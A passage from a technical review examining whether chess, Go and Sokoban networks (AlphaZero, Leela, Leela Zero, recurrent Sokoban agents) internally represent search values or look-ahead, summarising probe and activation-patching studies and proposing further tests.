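Schut and colleagues expected many of the search-derived vectors to apply to only one position or to describe familiar ideas, so they filtered the vectors in two stages. For the teachability test, they used prototypes, which are other positions whose preferred and inferior lines also meet the vector's conditions. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then measured how often the two versions chose the same move on the remaining prototypes.

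The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training on a concept's prototypes improved the student's choices on new prototypes much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

The novelty test measured how accurately each vector could be rebuilt from activations on AlphaZero's games and from activations on human games. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction throughout, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first stage. Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

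Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and went on to solve new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
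|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. The sample was small, there was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

The teaching results suggest that each surviving vector picks out positions that share something useful for choosing a move. The student's improvement is the stronger evidence because it was compared with the effect of random positions. The grandmasters learned from boards and lines of play, without access to the activations, so their results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's preferences but not whether one pass of its network represents the values behind them.

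### Each position is a separate pass

This work is hard to apply to search values mainly because the activations come from positions all along each line. The network processes each position in a separate pass, with the moves leading to it already played. Showing that a single pass represents the search's preferences would require finding information about them in the activations for the root position.

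One of the puzzles illustrates the difference. AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack Black's knight, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then retreats the bishop. A grandmaster moved the bishop directly to its final square. The detour matters because in one line, several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better if the pawn's advance has weakened the king's defences, but losing if the pawn hasn't moved.

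When the network receives the position after the queen sacrifice, the input shows where the pawn is. In the root position, the pawn has not moved, so the network would have to compute that the detour provokes the advance and that the advance will matter later. A vector that separates the two later positions shows only that the network can distinguish them when it receives them as input.

The search also prefers a line largely because the value head gave high estimates to positions on and beyond it, so the same network's activations on those positions must contain much of the information behind the preference. A vector that reads out v(s) could meet most of the conditions, but only if they applied to every second position, because the sign of v(s) changes with every move. Schut and colleagues apply the conditions this way for concepts that concern only one player.

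The surviving vectors probably represent something more specific than v(s). A vector for general advantage would select good positions of many kinds, and studying those probably wouldn't help the student so much more than studying random positions. Schut and colleagues also describe recognizable themes in the puzzles, such as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. Still, comparing the vectors with v(s) would show how much they represent beyond it.

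To adapt the method to the root position, researchers could run the network once on that position and take the activations at each move's starting and landing squares. Using thousands of positions, they would look for a single direction along which the better of two moves scores higher, then test it on new positions. To count as evidence that the network represents the search's values, this direction would have to rank moves better than the policy head's probabilities do.

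### The missing direct test

The most direct test would predict Q(s,a) from the network's activations for the root position and compare the result with a prediction from its outputs alone. A limited literature search found no such study, but it covered little of the work since mid-2025, so one may exist.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) examines a network of this type and describes how the search's Q-values relate to two of the network's output heads, one for the chances of a win, draw or loss and one for the number of moves left. Describing this relationship does not test whether the network's inner layers represent the Q-values.

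The necessary data are easy to obtain, because Leela's search already stores Q for every move. However, the labels would depend on when the search stops. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela stops searching a position in training games once further visits barely change the visit shares, so the number of simulations varies between positions. The weight of the prior in the visit-share formula, λ, varies with it, so a baseline that estimates Q from the outputs would need the right λ for each position.

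In match play, the search stops once no other move can overtake the most visited one. This saves time without affecting the chosen move, but it leaves the alternatives with fewer visits and less reliable values. Leela can also add a small bonus for shorter wins, based on the predicted number of moves left. This bonus can give a move extra visits, but it is not included in the move's Q.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by running every search for the same number of simulations, with early stopping and the bonus switched off. The values would be more accurate, but they would differ somewhat from those that shaped the network's training targets. Researchers could check whether the difference matters by labelling the same positions again with the original training settings. If the activations predicted the long-search values better than the training-search values, even after allowing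 for the greater noise in the shorter searches, the network would represent something closer to the true value of a move than to the estimate behind its training target.

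## Does the network represent the future moves on which the values depend?

If a network calculated a search value in one pass, by a method at all like the search's, it would have to represent some of the later moves the value depends on. Researchers have looked for these moves in networks more thoroughly than they have looked for the values.

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether the Leela network uses look-ahead, which means representing later moves and using that representation to choose the present one. The network learned from the results of searches that an earlier model had run, so it is a clear case of a network trained to imitate tree search.

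### Selecting puzzles that need look-ahead

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first move is good because of the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

The policy head computes a move's score from its starting and landing squares, so the researchers guessed that earlier layers similarly store information about future moves at the squares involved. Information about the rook's move, for example, would be stored at h4.

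They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a recorded principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) at least three moves long. They removed every puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, because such puzzles may not require look-ahead. They also removed puzzles in which Leela gave any of the solver's moves less than 50%, because it is unclear which line to look for when Leela gets the answer wrong. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

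### Patching the third move's square

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues needed a similar position in which the solution fails. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those where Leela's probability for the solution dropped below 10% but the small network's output hardly changed, and chose the one where it changed least. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)).

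In the early layers, the square with the altered piece had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, it was the first move's landing square, which the policy head uses directly. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

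For comparison, the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle gave an average reduction of 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. This comparison is strict because the most influential square can differ from puzzle to puzzle, while the hypothesis specified the third move's square in advance.

The landing square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The second explanation is consistent with minimax, where removing Black's best reply can only raise the value of White's move or leave it unchanged. But a network that represented only its own side's future moves would give the same result.

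### From the third move back to the first

Leela's transformer passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights, which set how much information goes from each square to every other. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, 360 in total.

One head, the twelfth in the twelfth layer, had by far the largest average effect when the researchers patched its output. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This weight is therefore crucial in some puzzles, but the network must have other ways of using the third move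 in many of the rest.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move. In the example, a rook head could connect h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack.

To test this, they took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and cut the connections from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that moves there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or connections from a random square, had little effect.

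This experiment comes closer than the others to testing for values because it removes information about what the third move achieves. That information could be a value, but it could also be a simple fact, such as the rook attacking the king.

### Decoding the third move

The link between the two squares suggested a design for a probe. Let t be the first move's landing square, which the policy output supplies, and let h(y) be the activations at square y. The probe gives every square the score

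score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

where U and V are learned matrices that reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities for where the third move lands. Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It found the right square in 92% of test puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

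The probe therefore relies on something the network learned in training. The control does not show how well a probe could do with learned features that involve no look-ahead, such as which squares near the king are poorly defended. Combined with the information that White starts with a knight sacrifice on g6, such features might narrow down the third move considerably. The high accuracy also depends on the choice of positions, which have nearly forced lines that Leela solves. Without the patching results, the 92% accuracy would be much weaker evidence of look-ahead.

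### Effects on the value head

An appendix to the conference version of the study repeats the interventions, measuring the value head's win probability instead of the probability of the right move, and finds similar results. Intervening on the attention head that links the third move to the first had about the same effect as before, reducing the log odds of a win by 0.49. An attention head in the fourteenth layer, which had not stood out for the policy, was also very important for the value. Jenner and colleagues expected the two outputs to respond alike because most of the computation happens in the layers they share.

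This result connects the line of moves the network represents to its estimate of value. In a puzzle with only one winning move, the position and that move have nearly the same value, so a network that no longer represented the winning line should lower both the move's probability and its estimate of the position's value.

But the estimate is v(s), which the network has to output anyway. A value head that raised its estimate whenever the shared layers detected a winning tactic would respond the same way, even if the network represented no value for the move. The appendix also doesn't compare the two effects within each puzzle. If the line carried a value, interventions that lowered the win probability more should usually lower the move's probability more.

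### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still decode the squares these moves landed on, but accuracy fell the further ahead the move was. For the seventh move, accuracy was only slightly better than on a network with random weights, and patching the move's landing square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. The network therefore seems to look ahead about seven moves at most, and the evidence is much stronger for the third and fifth moves.

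The effect of the fifth move depended heavily on the type of puzzle. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move landed elsewhere, and weakest when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The effect of the third move ranked the puzzle types in the same order, and the same attention head often carried information from the fifth move back to the first. Cruz infers that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances into the future.

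The probes also identified the opponent's replies accurately, although patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. The network therefore has information about replies, which any value calculation would need, but these experiments don't show how it uses that information.

To find out whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz searched over four million puzzles for positions with two plausible solutions. Leela had to assign each first move a probability of at least 30%, and assign fairly high probability to each line's continuation. The two lines also had to use different squares for the first and third moves, and neither could depend on a quick checkmate. Only 609 puzzles met all the conditions.

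Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. The results support this in that later moves in both lines affect the output, but they don't show that the network compares the lines before the policy head. A softmax makes one move more likely whenever the score of another falls. Suppose the two first moves have probabilities of 50% and 45%. If patching lowers the second one's score by 1, the probability of the other rises to 70%, even though its score hasn't changed.

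The sample was also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups shown. In at least half of the puzzles, the network already noticeably favored one line.

### How separately does the network assess its moves?

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. The researchers trained a simpler substitute for each attention and feed-forward stage. Each substitute has 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active at any square, and approximates the original stage's output as a weighted sum of those active features. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square".

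For each candidate move, they identified the 100 features whose removal changed the move's probability most. They then compared the two most probable moves in each position by dividing the number of shared features by the number of features in either set:

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | about 3 |
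| Two moves with similar probabilities | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Removing an early feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. In positions with a clear preference, the average effects were 67.1% and 1.8%. The paper describes this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

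Part of the separation may come from the method. The paper's notation identifies each active feature by its square. If the comparison also distinguishes features by square, it finds no overlap between two moves that use the same kind of feature on different squares. The policy head also promotes separation because it scores each move from that move's own two squares. By the last layer, nearly all the influence of the important features came from those squares.

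The network could compute each move separately and still represent a value for each one. But separate computation fits poorly with an exact use of the visit-share formula, which would require the network to adjust its score for move B when move A became better. The weak influence between moves suggests that the network mostly scores each move on its own and that the softmax then compares the scores. This evidence is limited because the 1.8% applies to positions where one move was clearly preferred and there was little to compare.

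The researchers did find features for value. In the last layer, one feature is active on every square when the network's predicted value for the position, v(s), is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. The first interpretation was right in 89.9% of the cases where the feature was active, and the second in 83.1%. Neither feature describes the value of a particular move. The paper lists only a selection of features, so features for the values of single moves may exist.

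The paper also analyses the knight sacrifice on g6 in BT4. Features for a rook attack are active at h4, and a later attention feature carries information from there to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' account, although the network and method are different.

In another position, the network's move probabilities only loosely follow the moves' true values. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers copied the feature for an opposing rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, which makes sense because the capture would be bad if the pawn were defended. But when they removed a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%, although that pawn has no bearing on the checkmate. A network that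 correctly represented this move's value as +1 and chose by value would play it with or without the pawn.

The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer, but less in the middle layers' attention than elsewhere. The variance they miss could contain information about values.

### Ladders in Go

A network can also learn the right response to a long line of play without representing the moves in it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and each move forces the next. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless one of the defender's stones lies in the path. The value of starting or continuing the chase can therefore depend on a single distant stone, called a ladder breaker.

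Du built 50 pairs of positions, each with one position that had a ladder breaker and one that didn't. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it (geometric means). So the policy had learned to distinguish the two cases, much as a search would.

Each layer of Leela Zero has 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. Du copied one channel's activations in the first five layers from the position with a breaker to the one without. These 1,805 numbers accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most influential channel accounted for 15.7% of the difference.

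The important channel doesn't appear to represent the ladder's moves or its value. When Du moved an attacking stone so that there was no ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, though the network's move preferences changed completely. The channel seems to mark whether there is a stone in a certain direction, and later layers presumably combine this with evidence that a ladder has begun. The judgement also forms about as early as it can, since information in this network travels at most two points per layer in each direction.

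Activity in other channels looked like a playout of the ladder, but patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the decision. Researchers using only probes or pictures of the activations might have mistaken this activity for look-ahead. Du concludes that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics to read ladders and does not search internally.

The experiment covered only simple breakers, mostly one direction of ladder, and two starting lengths. It left out other lengths because the network judged them much less accurately. Du attributes those errors to the rarity of long ladders in real games. The errors would also be expected if the network used a heuristic, since a procedure that followed the chase step by step should depend less on how familiar the ladder's length is.

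Ladders may be unusually easy to judge with a shortcut. Their moves are forced and follow a straight diagonal, so checking for a stone on that diagonal often gives the right answer. The Go result shows that a policy can reflect the outcome of a long line of moves without calculating it. But the combinations in the chess puzzles are more varied, so this result doesn't undermine the evidence for look-ahead in chess.

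### Could tactical patterns explain the chess results?

The chess network might have learned many patterns, such as "sacrifice a knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape". Such a pattern would depend on information at h4, so patching that square would lower the probability of the sacrifice. The pattern would also allow a probe to predict the rook's move.

The experiments are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The important square changes with the third move, the relevant attention heads depend on which piece moves there, and similar mechanisms appear for the fifth move. There is no obvious reason why unrelated patterns would share this structure. But the network uses different heads in different types of puzzle, with one more important for checkmates and another for lines that win in other ways. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether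 the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

The two may not be entirely distinct, because a rule that applies to any piece, on any square and at several distances into the future is close to a procedure for looking ahead. The evidence suggests that the network uses such general rules in many tactical positions, but does not show that it uses them everywhere.

The selection of puzzles is a more serious limit. Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" in the first version of the paper, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single link from the third move to the first also mattered less than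 the same head's other weights combined. Leela could process ordinary positions, which have several reasonable moves and no tactic, quite differently.

The selection of puzzles also makes it harder to study values. Each puzzle has only one good move, so a network could mark that move with a simple yes or no, and on these puzzles the mark would be almost impossible to distinguish from a value. Even clear evidence that the network looks ahead on them would not show that it represents how good a move is.

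### From a line of play to a value

A line of play shows which moves the network represents, but not what value it assigns them. The same three moves might win a queen in one position and a pawn in another. To connect the moves to values, researchers would need to find a quantity in the network that changes with the line's result while the moves stay the same.

Researchers could look for values in the link between the third and first moves. Each of Leela's attention heads has only 32 dimensions, so the information passing along this link is a set of 32 numbers. Researchers could collect pairs of positions with the same best line but different results, and train a probe to predict the first move's search value from those numbers. If the probe could identify the third move but not how much it gains, the head would be carrying the move without its value. Accurate predictions would be evidence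 that the head carries a value only if the probe also did better than one given the move probabilities and v(s).

Patching could test whether the network uses such a value. Jenner and colleagues chose altered positions in which the right move became clearly bad, so their experiments couldn't reveal a gradual response. Researchers could instead use alterations that reduce the gain from the line by different amounts. According to the visit-share formula, lowering B's value in the three-move example from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 should reduce B's log odds by about 0.65, 1.69 and 2.56. If the network used only a yes-or-no mark, the log odds would change little until the line failed altogether, and then fall sharply.

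A gradual response could still come from a preference score rather than a value, but the value head's output, v(s), would help tell which. Suppose researchers edit the third move of an inferior line so that the line appears to win more. If the network represents values, v(s) should hardly change while the line remains worse than the best one, and should begin to rise with the line's apparent value once it becomes the best. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a preference score.

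Positions with a single good defence would test whether the network accounts for the opponent's replies. If a tempting sacrifice fails only because Black has one strong reply, removing the network's information about that reply should raise both the sacrifice's probability and v(s). The lack of an effect from second moves in the existing puzzles is weak evidence on this question, because the opponent's best reply in those puzzles doesn't save the game.

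Even if all these tests succeeded, the network might represent a different value from the one the search computed. In the earlier example where Black has two replies to B, a network that represented only the main line would arrive at about 0.25 instead of the search's average of 0.3.

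## What do networks trained in other ways show about values inside a policy?

Researchers have found representations of later moves in Leela, but they have not shown that the network assigns values to those moves. Networks trained in other ways help show what such a value would look like and how easily something else can be mistaken for one. Leela's policy head learns from visit shares, which partly reflect the search values. The other networks learned from rewards, from step-by-step records of a search, or from an engine's evaluations and moves.

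### Plans learned from reward

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. The network wasn't trained on targets from a search, and it had no model of the game to search with.

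The Sokoban network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. It runs these layers three times before each move, which gives it fewer steps of computation than Leela's 15 layers. But it keeps its activations between moves and can continue its earlier computation, while Leela starts again with every position.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: whether and from which direction the player will later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player will push a box off it. Probes that used only the network's 32 activations at that square did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes considerably but barely changed the activation probes, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square. Jenner and colleagues made a similar guess about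 where Leela stores future moves.

To test whether the network uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. Normally the network takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to one other square. The edit counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route:

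| Layer edited | Player's route: probe directions | Player's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random directions varied widely between the five sets the researchers tried, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in the first layer. In the third layer, the difference is large for both kinds of route.

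These experiments show that the network represents what it is going to do and acts on that representation, but not that it represents how good the plan is. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the decoded plan first follows an obvious but blocked route, then changes to a longer one that works. They interpret this as the network evaluating its plans, but a network could drop a blocked route without assigning it a value.

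The decoded plan also improved when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports the same effect in a similar network, and no correlation between thinking time and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to expand. The network may therefore improve its plan step by step without working through positions as A* does.

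The same combination of probes and edits could test whether Leela represents the values of moves, but finding a plan this way would only add to the evidence that Leela looks ahead.

### A quantity that behaves partly like a value

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a Sokoban network plans. The network learned from rewards over two billion moves. The researchers inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which has one activation per square, and classified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements. One path channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move down.

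The network builds a path by first marking short segments at the boxes and the targets. It then extends them square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, either straight or around a corner. A wall produces a negative activation, which spreads back along the path and can erase it. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

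Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a Q function, which gives the expected total reward after each possible action. Targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation. Both spread along the path, and the network generally follows the direction with the highest activation.

An experiment supports part of the comparison. In one level, the network extended a path backward from the target until it hit a wall. Negative activation spread back to an earlier junction, and the network switched to another branch. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of switching. The activation at the junction therefore depends on what happens further along the path and affects the choice of route. No experiment on Leela has shown both for a quantity attached to a single move.

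However, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations do not encode a path's length at all. A Q function would reflect length because the game deducts 0.1 points for every move. If two routes to the same target take 5 and 15 moves, their total rewards differ by 1 point.

The network still usually picks the shorter route because it extends every path by a few squares at a time. The shorter path therefore usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this timing to make the network take the longer of two paths. The network's weights also favour "down" over "right", so in a level with two equally good routes, it chose to push the box down first.

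This is a real example of a network that reproduces a preference without representing the values that justify it. A probe could still accurately predict which of two routes the network would take, and an edit could switch it between them. Only comparing the activations with the size of the reward shows whether the network represents the values or just the preference. In Leela, pairs of positions with the same best line but different gains would allow this comparison.

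The network also has a value head, which estimates the total future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, a plan that covers 20 squares would lower the estimate by about 2 points, the penalty for 20 moves. The network could then estimate the value of the whole position well without assigning a value to each path. Leela's value head might likewise respond to a line of play that the network represents, even if the network has no separate values for moves.

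The researchers also compared their channels with earlier probes for the same movements. They used each to try to make the network take a different action:

| Movement | Edits to the channels | Edits along the probe's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 86.3% successful | 82.5% successful |
| Player | 53.2% successful | 20.7% successful |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The player's channels have a lower success rate partly because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included times when it was.

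They also tested which channels carry the plan from one move to the next. For each group of channels, they replaced the stored activations with ones the network had computed from the previous observation alone. This reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap, since replacing the activations of 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

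There is little reason to expect the same mechanism in Leela. Its attention heads can connect distant squares in one step, so it doesn't have to extend a path square by square, and this timing effect need not arise. The difference in training matters even more. Reward training requires only that the network choose good actions. Visit shares also depend on how much better one move is than another, so training a network to predict them is more likely to make it represent the size of that difference. The absence of true values in the Sokoban network is therefore only weak evidence that Leela lacks them too, but it is a reason to interpret positive results in Leela with caution.

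### Why an unsupervised probe found the ball

The Pong agents that Dumas and colleagues studied also learned from rewards, playing first against themselves and later against earlier versions as well. They were trained with PPO, in which the value network's estimates help determine how much each action's probability rises or falls. Values therefore influence the policy's training more directly than in AlphaZero, where they act through the visit shares.

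The loss for the unsupervised probe helps explain why it found the position of the ball in the policy network, where the supervised probes had found the value. Let s be the game from one player's perspective, s′ the same moment from the other's, and f the probe's reading, which should lie between −1 and +1. Training minimizes

(f(s) + f(s′))² + w · [(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term is zero when the probe's outputs for the two players are negatives of each other, as the two players' values should be. The second term, with weight w, prevents the probe from outputting zero for every position.

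Suppose the probe outputs +1 if the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 if it is on the player's own side. Both terms are then zero, the lowest possible loss. Now suppose the game is nearly even and the probe outputs the correct values, 0.1 and −0.1. The first term is still zero, but the second is w · (0.81 + 0.81), or 1.62w. So when the game is close, which by these agents' own estimates was most of the time, a probe that tracks the ball's position has a lower loss than one that gives an accurate value.

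Dumas and colleagues found the value with the unsupervised method in the late layers of the value network, where it was presumably more prominent. Changing w did not help much in the policy network. They also tried removing information about the ball before training the probe, but did not test this step thoroughly.

The same problem would arise in chess. A probe that outputs +1 for the side with more material and −1 for the side with less would also change sign when the players swap perspectives, and it would have a lower loss than a probe that outputs a graded value. An unsupervised probe on Leela could therefore find material balance and miss a value that the network does represent.

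The supervised result is harder to apply to networks trained to imitate search. Dumas and colleagues reported no score, so we can't tell whether the ball's position would have predicted the value equally well. A useful test, proposed by a commenter on their post, would be to move the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts and check whether the probe's reading changes as expected reward would. The labels also rated the whole game state, so even a high score would have been evidence for something like v(s), not for a value of each action.

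### Networks trained on every step of a search

Leela's training data includes the result of each search but not the steps that led to it. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the search steps. The task is to find the highest reward in a hidden tree. At each step, the model chooses a state to visit, then receives a noisy estimate of the average reward below that state and a list of the state's children. Everything it has received so far remains in its input.

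Kim and colleagues first proved that a transformer could carry out several search algorithms exactly if its weights had the right values. The simplest algorithm that uses the estimates always visits a child of the state with the highest one. Three layers are enough for it:

- The first layer marks which states the search has visited and which it has only seen listed as children.
- The second copies each visited state's estimate to its unvisited children.
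- The third compares the copies and selects the highest.

For example, if the search has visited two states with estimates of 0.4 and 0.7, each with unvisited children, the model picks one of the children of the second state at random.

A 12-layer version carries out UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search without learned priors. For every state, it adds up the estimates from the simulations that passed through that state and counts the visits. A later layer combines these totals into selection scores. In a fully positive finding, activations in known places would likewise hold the statistics of every node, and later layers would use them to choose a move.

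The proof shows only that such weights exist, and it assumes a simplified transformer. For a search of 50 steps in a tree with two children per state, the 12-layer version of that transformer needs 726 activations per token (26 + 7 · 50 · 2). The models that Kim and colleagues trained had 8 layers and 512 activations per token, so they can't have learned a direct copy of it. They might have learned a more compact version.

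In tests on new trees and mazes, the trained models found rewards about as well as the algorithms they imitated. The researchers also gave each model and its algorithm the same search history and compared their probabilities for the next state. These differed little for algorithms that choose directly among the unvisited states, but much more for those that work down from the root, including UCT.

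Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the training records, which left out the path from the root to the chosen state, so the model had to work out the whole descent in one step. They add that some choices can come in a different order without affecting the outcome. Either way, a model can match a search algorithm's results without matching its decisions. So if Leela's network played about as strongly as a search, that would not be evidence that it computes the search's values.

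Kim and colleagues studied the trained models' behaviour and did not probe their activations. The estimates are part of the input, so if a probe could read a state's estimate from the activations, the model might simply have copied it. Averages would be a better target. If three simulations below a state returned 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, their average, 0.5, would not appear in the input, and the model would have to compute it. A linear probe could also average the three numbers itself, so the test would need a baseline that receives the same numbers.

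The construction shows that a transformer of moderate depth can store and compare statistics for many nodes, which removes one possible objection to the idea that Leela represents search values. But the constructed transformer is given these values, while Leela receives only a single position and would have to compute the values of later positions before it could combine them.

### Search without values

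A network can also learn to search without any node values. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small transformer searches a tree for a goal at the end of one branch. Its input includes only where it has been and whether it has reached a dead end, and it gets a reward only at the goal. Yang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on trees of depth one and then depth two leads to depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before going back to try another.

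The model needs two attention heads. One tracks the branches already tried from the current node and lowers their scores. The other detects a dead end and raises the score for going back. Neither stores an estimate of how good a branch is, yet the model also succeeds on trees deeper than those it trained on.

When training favours early success and some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, the model learns to try the likelier branches first. Its scores then rank the branches, but a ranking does not require a value for each branch.

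Depth-first search suits this task because each branch either leads to the goal or does not. Visit shares in chess depend on graded evaluations, so a network could not reproduce them just by recording which moves had failed. Still, the example shows that finding exploration and backtracking inside a network would not establish that it represents values.

### A search built into the network

An older design was trained on a search's moves and also ran a search inside the network. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, replaced the statistics of Monte Carlo tree search with vectors and let training determine what the vectors contain. They trained the network, also on Sokoban, to predict the moves chosen by an ordinary search with about 2,000 simulations per move. The training data did not include the search's visit shares or values.

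In ordinary search, a new evaluation R changes the average of a move with N visits as follows:

Q ← Q + (R − Q) / (N + 1)

An MCTSnet updates a node's vector h in a similar form:

h ← h + g · f

Here f is a proposed change and g, between 0 and 1, determines how much of it to apply. Learned networks compute both from the node's vector, the vector of the child that the simulation has just visited, the move and its reward. If one number in h were Q and another were N, the network could reproduce the ordinary average by learning to set g to 1/(N + 1) and f to R − Q for the first number. But the networks are trained only to choose the right final move, so the vectors might contain something quite different.

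With 25 simulations per move, the MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. With the same number of simulations, an ordinary search with a learned value function solved about 30%, and one that also had a learned policy solved about 65%. A version of the MCTSnet whose simulated moves left the position unchanged did worse, so the network used information from the positions it visited.

Guez and colleagues credit the vectors, which can hold more information than an average and a visit count. The comparison can't isolate their contribution, because the MCTSnet also learned how to update the nodes, which lines to explore and how to choose the final move. The researchers did not try to decode Q from the vectors. Doing so would be informative because each node has its own vector, so it is clear where to look. A failure to find Q would suggest that even a network with a built-in search tree can learn good moves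 from a search without representing its values.

We would learn less about Leela from a success, because MCTSnet uses the true rules of the game to generate each later position and processes it as a separate input, much as AlphaZero's full program does. Leela computes its output in a single pass, without those positions as input.

### The same games with three kinds of target

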